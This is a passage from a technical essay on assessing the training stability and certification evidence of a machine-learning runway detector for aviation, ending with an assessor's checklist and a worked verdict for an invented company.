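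Distillation keeps a new model close to its predecessor. The new model learns from a mixture of the correct label and the old model's score:

target = (1 − a) · label + a · old score

The target is 0.8 when the label is 1, the old detector's score is 0.6 and a = 0.5. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* that training on such targets is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on the number of changed outputs. The method performed strongly against other methods on a wide range of data sets and networks.

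Distilling from the old model is useful when the company updates an approved detector, because the crew is used to the old detector and the safety case is based on it. But the new model also inherits some of the old one's errors. One variant tries to limit this by weakening the pull towards the old model on examples that the old model got wrong. Distillation also doesn't make the original algorithm more stable, since the old model becomes one of the inputs to training. Ten detectors distilled from the same predecessor may agree closely, but a different predecessor would have produced ten different detectors.

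### Making every run identical

Bitwise deterministic training gives exactly the same weights every time, but it fixes only the rounding and doesn't make training stable against other changes. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit change to a weight still had its full effect under deterministic training.

Identical results are also easy to lose. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training library, gives identical results only within one release on one platform, and it stops with an error when an operation has no deterministic version.

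How much deterministic training slows a developer down depends on the method. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that PyTorch's global setting adds 20–30% to training time, whereas rewriting the one operation that caused the nondeterminism added about 1%. For large language models, *DASH* (2026) reports minimal overhead for most operations, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training process of its V4 model deterministic. The extra time is often worthwhile because partition voting and clean experiments on a single factor both depend on deterministic training. The medical paper also replaces the random initial weights with ones calculated from a formula. That leaves no initialisation seed to vary, but a developer could still change one weight slightly and see how many outputs change.

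### Picking the best of 20 seeds

A developer who dislikes the spread might train 20 detectors and keep the one with the best validation score. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. How much of this is real depends on why the scores differ. Choosing the best of 20 networks from Jordan's longest runs (standard deviation 0.149 points on the test set, 0.033 in true accuracy) would appear to gain 0.28 points. The expected real gain is

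1.87 × 0.033² / 0.149 = 0.014 points

so 95% of the apparent improvement is luck. On ordinary images the company would gain far more by putting some of the 20 networks into an ensemble, if the aircraft's computer can run them.

Selection can also make an unstable algorithm look stable. If the company repeated the whole procedure many times, the best scores would vary only about half as much as the scores of single runs, because the best of 20 runs nearly always scores high. But two of the selected networks would still disagree on about as many images as any other two networks. The company should therefore keep the scores and outputs of all 20 runs so that an assessor can compare the selected detector with the rest.

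## Judging the evidence for a fixed model

An assessor who approves the runway detector approves one particular list of weights. Some engineers conclude that the assessor should test that detector thoroughly and ignore how much retrained versions would differ. This argument is largely right if the company will never retrain the detector, although a stability analysis can still help the company find images it ought to test. The argument is much weaker for a detector that will receive updates.

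### Testing the finished model

Durand and colleagues compare certifying a network to qualifying a piece of hardware. They argue that certification requires only the finished model (its architecture, hyperparameters and weights) and a set of test images that the developers have never seen. They also encourage companies to keep records of the training data, but think these "might not be as critical" for certification, since the same data could have produced many different models.

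*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which draws on the certification company TÜV Austria's experience, also treats independent tests of the final model as central. TÜV Austria's own certificate covers the development process too, so the emphasis on testing is no reason to ignore how a company trains its models.

Testing the finished model is statistically sound. Suppose the detector that the company wants to install makes 235 errors on the 10,000 test images. At 95% confidence, its true error rate is then below 2.6%. This calculation doesn't depend on how the detector was trained, so it would hold even if the company had bought the detector or chosen its random seed arbitrarily.

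The calculation assumes the test images are independent. If they came in groups of ten nearly identical frames that the detector always got right or wrong together, the upper limit would be about 3.3%, and the test would no longer support the 3% requirement.

It also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the detector. A model with a true error rate of 3.3% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the company trained 20 such models and tested them all, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. So the assessor needs to know something about the detector's history to interpret even a test of the finished model.

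Durand and colleagues guard against this by having a separate team hold back some images from every data-collection campaign. That team runs the tests and tells the developers only the general characteristics of the failures. Durand and colleagues also want the applicant to confirm that nobody used a test image in development. Without records of the training data, which they consider less critical, the applicant would have to rely on its access controls alone.

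A thorough test also has to measure more than the average error. Lacasa and colleagues fitted normal and Laplace distributions to the errors of their fuselage network, and both underestimated how often extreme errors occurred. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) likewise relies on statistical validation, applied to several networks that together estimate fatigue damage.

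### Failure rates too low to test

One reply is that tests can't show failure rates as low as aviation requires. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, which is why a rate of 5% took 59 runs. A rate of one failure in 100,000 hours would therefore take about 300,000 hours without a failure. One failure in 100,000 hours is roughly the highest rate acceptable for a major failure on the scale that Durand and colleagues reproduce, and catastrophic failures have to be 10,000 times rarer.

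Showing that a system meets their illustrative requirement of one failure in 10,000 approaches would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline made just over 400 flights a week, so this would have taken it nearly a year and a half. Simulation is faster, but the failure rate it gives is only as accurate as the simulator. In their demonstration, which they deliberately stopped early, the estimate was 58 failures in 10,000 approaches. One remedy they suggest is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

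The reply is correct about testing, but a stability analysis doesn't supply the missing evidence. The company's 93 retrainings with everything varied concern error limits of a few per cent, so they provide no evidence about a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours.

A detector that misses a snow-covered runway in one frame will probably miss it in the next three as well. Four failures in a row are therefore probably more common than the one in about 1.2 million sequences expected from independent errors at a rate of 3%. This weakens an argument the company might make, that the aircraft misses a runway only if the detector fails on several frames in a row. Durand and colleagues instead rely on the system around the network, which rejects detections with low confidence or an implausible shape and compares the result with other position estimates, such as GPS.

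### Behaviour that the test images don't reveal

Experiments on underspecification have shown that models with equal test scores can behave differently on unfamiliar images. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that training can introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual engineering activities can't measure or prevent.

The company can test the finished detector in fog, snow and any other conditions it has thought of. Even if it never updates that detector, retrained versions can help it find other conditions that matter, because measuring their disagreement doesn't require labels. Two detectors' error rates add up to at least their disagreement rate. Suppose the company collects unlabelled images at a new airport, and its retrained detectors disagree on 10% of them. Their average error rate there is at least 5%, well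 above the limit. The installed detector may be better than average, so the company should label the disputed images and test it on them.

Low disagreement, however, doesn't imply a low error rate. Suppose the people who labelled the images marked disused runways as runways, although the requirement covers only those in use. Every retrained detector will learn the same mistake, so the disagreement rate on these images will be close to zero. If the same people labelled the test images, the test will count the wrong outputs as correct. Stability doesn't reveal this kind of fault, so the company needs an independent check, such as new labels from pilots who haven't seen the original ones.

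### Backup detectors

A stable algorithm can be a disadvantage if the company wants a second detector as a backup. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) assessed a system that uses networks to recognise the lamps and other devices connected to an aircraft's computers. They concluded that the emergency-lighting version must not fail through a single common cause, so parts of it need dissimilar redundant channels.

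Two runs of the same algorithm are not very dissimilar. If both detectors have error rate e and disagree on a share d of the images, both are wrong on

c = e − d/2

For an error rate of 2.5%, this gives:

| Pair of detectors | Disagreement | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0% | 2.5% |
| Different initial weights | 1.7% | 1.65% |
| Everything varied | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Statistically independent errors | 4.9% | 0.06% |

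A system that raises an alarm whenever the detectors disagree misses the errors in the last column. Retraining with new initial weights removes only a third of them, while a backup with independent errors would remove almost all. The company can make the errors more independent by giving the backup a different kind of sensor, different training data or a method without machine learning. Each channel can still be stable on its own. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) proposes making the members of an ensemble different and combining them to detect unfamiliar inputs.

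### Updates

Retraining creates a new model, and some of the evidence for the old one no longer applies. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) estimated the probability that a taxiing aircraft steered by a network's output would stay within two metres of the runway's centreline. Their calculation used a statistical model fitted partly to the network's own estimates, so a retrained network with different errors would need a new fit. They warn more generally that changing a machine-learning component can invalidate an assurance case (the structured argument that a system is dependable), even if an authority has already accepted it.

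In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) put retrained models under version control and have significant updates trigger recertification. Their case study is a system that detects vehicles from surveillance aircraft. Monitoring showed that the system was encountering vehicles or conditions missing from its data, but the project had no structured procedure for updates after certification.

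Engineers who favour testing the finished model can treat every update as another fixed model and test it. That is necessary, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier work the company can keep. Suppose an update trained with new flights and a new seed has the average error rate of 2.5%, or 250 errors, and disagrees with the installed detector on 2.8% of the test images. About 148 of its errors would be new. If the company had based its operating limitations on the old detector's errors, it would have to study more than half of the new detector's errors from scratch. The stability analysis lets the company predict this before it promises regular updates.

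### Accident investigations

Vidot and colleagues list the accident investigator among the people who may need an explanation of a model's behaviour. To reproduce a failure, the investigator needs only the installed weights, the on-board software and the recorded images, so the detector doesn't have to be rebuilt and its training doesn't have to be stable. Rebuilding the detector from its data would confirm that the training records are genuine, but this requires exact reproducibility rather than stability.

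If the investigator suspects that certain training images caused the failure, they can test this by retraining the model with and without those images. The less stable the algorithm is, the more runs this takes. The company should therefore archive everything needed for retraining, even if it never plans to update the model.

### What changes at low criticality

Part of the disagreement comes from applicants working at different assurance levels. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined whether a network could satisfy the existing standards at level D. In their workflow, the network is trained before the software process begins, and the software engineers treat the finished network as a set of detailed requirements. At level D, the software standard has no objectives for such requirements,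 so nobody has to trace the weights back to anything. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a company can meet every applicable objective.

The same workflow is hard to apply at higher levels, because engineers would have to trace the detailed requirements and show that their tests cover them, which nobody can do for millions of weights. Measuring how much of the code the tests execute doesn't help, because a single random input can execute all of a network's code. The result for level D therefore reflects the lower demands at that level and is not evidence that training is harmless. Sridhar and colleagues agree that machine learning generally requires thorough certification of development activities, with less emphasis at low criticality.

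Their method combines the scores for development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management into a weighted total out of 100. An assessor should be careful with such totals. With equal weights, scores of 95, 95, 95 and 40 give 81, which counts as "strong assurance". The total lets good test results offset missing training records, even though the assessor can't tell whether the test was fair without those records.

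Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, cover seven of EASA's objectives. They include the one on describing the model's architecture but leave out LM-11, and they acknowledge that an applicant needs more for a complete assurance case. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) recommends separating the people who build systems from those who evaluate them, and checking regularly that different certifiers agree. Certifiers are more likely to reach consistent results if they look for the same items and ask the same questions.

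### What the file should contain

| Item | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | whether the experiments support it |
| A dated plan with the acceptance levels, number of runs and definition of a failed run | whether the company chose these before it saw results |
| Checksums of the data, code and initial weights; all seeds and settings; software and hardware versions | whether the experiments used the algorithm that produced the installed detector |
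| A register of every run started, including crashed ones | whether any results are missing |
| Each model's score on each image, with the weather | whether the reported figures are correct |
| The number of candidates for installation, and the images used to compare them | whether the company selected a lucky model |
| Any mathematical proof, with evidence for each assumption | whether the proof applies to this algorithm |
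| Every departure from the plan, with the reason | whether the company gave itself extra chances to pass |

### Questions for the assessor

The order matters, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. **What does the company claim?** "The algorithm is stable" is too vague to test. "At least 95% of retrainings on sets drawn from these flights meet every error limit" is specific enough.
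2. **Did it fix the acceptance levels before the first run?** The assessor can compare the date of the plan with the training logs, or ask for the plan before training starts.
3. **Did it use the real algorithm?** The assessor picks a run at random and asks the company to repeat it in deterministic mode. The checksums of the final weights should match.
4. **Are all the runs there?** The computers' own job records should agree with the register.
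5. **Did it vary everything the claim covers?** The file should include runs in which all these factors vary together.
6. **Do the figures follow from the saved scores?** The assessor recalculates the disagreement rates and finds the worst model in each weather condition.
7. **Are there enough runs?** Ten passes out of ten don't support a claim about 95% of retrainings.
8. **Which images do all the models get wrong?** Someone should look at these for a shared cause, such as bad labels.
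9. **How did the company choose the installed detector?** If it kept the best of several models, the assessor needs the results of the others too.

### Faults to look for

Companies can make an algorithm look more stable than it is without intending to deceive anyone, for example by setting the acceptance levels after the runs. Once engineers know that retrained detectors disagree on 2.8% of images, a limit of 3% will seem reasonable to them, even if they would have chosen a lower one beforehand.

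Reporting only averages is another. In the runway company's final experiment, averages would have hidden the one detector that exceeded its limit in fog.

Varying a single factor can also make the spread look too small. When only the initial weights changed, the runway detectors' error rates varied less than half as much as when all the factors changed.

Discarding failed runs can change the conclusion. Suppose a company starts 65 runs, dismisses six as "technical failures" because the loss diverged, and reports 59 passes in 59 runs. That result would support a pass rate of at least 95%. Including the six failures lowers that to about 82%. The company may leave out a run that a power cut interrupted, but only if the plan allows this and the register records it.

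An undisclosed choice of seed is the hardest fault to detect from the results alone, because the chosen detector looks like any other good one. The job records may show that the company trained 20 candidates. If the company compared them on validation images, the final test is still fair, but it must disclose the selection and include it in the procedure it claims is stable. If it compared them on the test images, it needs a new test set.

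### The verdict on the runway detector

Suppose the invented company submits its detector as an aid that draws the pilot's attention to a runway, at level C. The company dated its plan before the first run, and the register matches the computers' job records. It chose the installed detector before testing it, and it kept only one test frame per landing. The detector's own test results are:

| Condition | Errors | Upper limit on the true error rate (95% confidence) | Highest permitted rate |
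|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 115 of 7,000 | 1.9% | 2% |
| Haze | 60 of 2,000 | 3.7% | 4% |
| Fog | 60 of 1,000 | 7.4% | 8% |
| All | 235 of 10,000 | 2.6% | 3% |

The assessor should accept that this detector meets its error limits on images like those in the test set. The direct tests justify this and would do so even if the algorithm were much less stable.

The stability analysis also meets the acceptance levels, with 92 of the 93 final runs passing, but the assessor should ask for two more things before closing LM-11.

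The company flipped 200 labels at random instead of concentrating on images that people are likely to mislabel. The disagreement was close to the 2% limit, so the company should repeat the 20 runs with the flips concentrated in images with haze and fog. If the new disagreement is above 2%, the analysis fails the limit for labelling mistakes, and the company has to improve its labels or its algorithm.

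The company should also explain the suspiciously low disagreement of 0.5% between supposedly identical runs. Training that stopped early would be a harmless explanation. If the software was in a different mode from the recorded one, the assessor should check the other records too. Approval should wait for both answers, because LM-11 appears to be compulsory at level C.

The acceptance should include a list of what the evidence doesn't cover. The company didn't test other hyperparameters, software versions or processors, and it drew all its training sets from flight data it already had. It also can't use a model from a second run of the same algorithm as an independent backup.

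The dependence on a few foggy flights is a reason to collect more of them before the first update, but not to reject the installed detector, which passed its own test in fog. Because the company discovered this weakness on the test images, it will need new fog images to test the updated detector.

Every later version also needs its own full test. The 93 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5% per retraining, and at that rate the chance of at least one bad version in ten updates is 40%. Any update trained on new flights is likely to make about 148 new errors. If the safety case allows only 100 unexamined errors, the company must also review these new errors before releasing the update.
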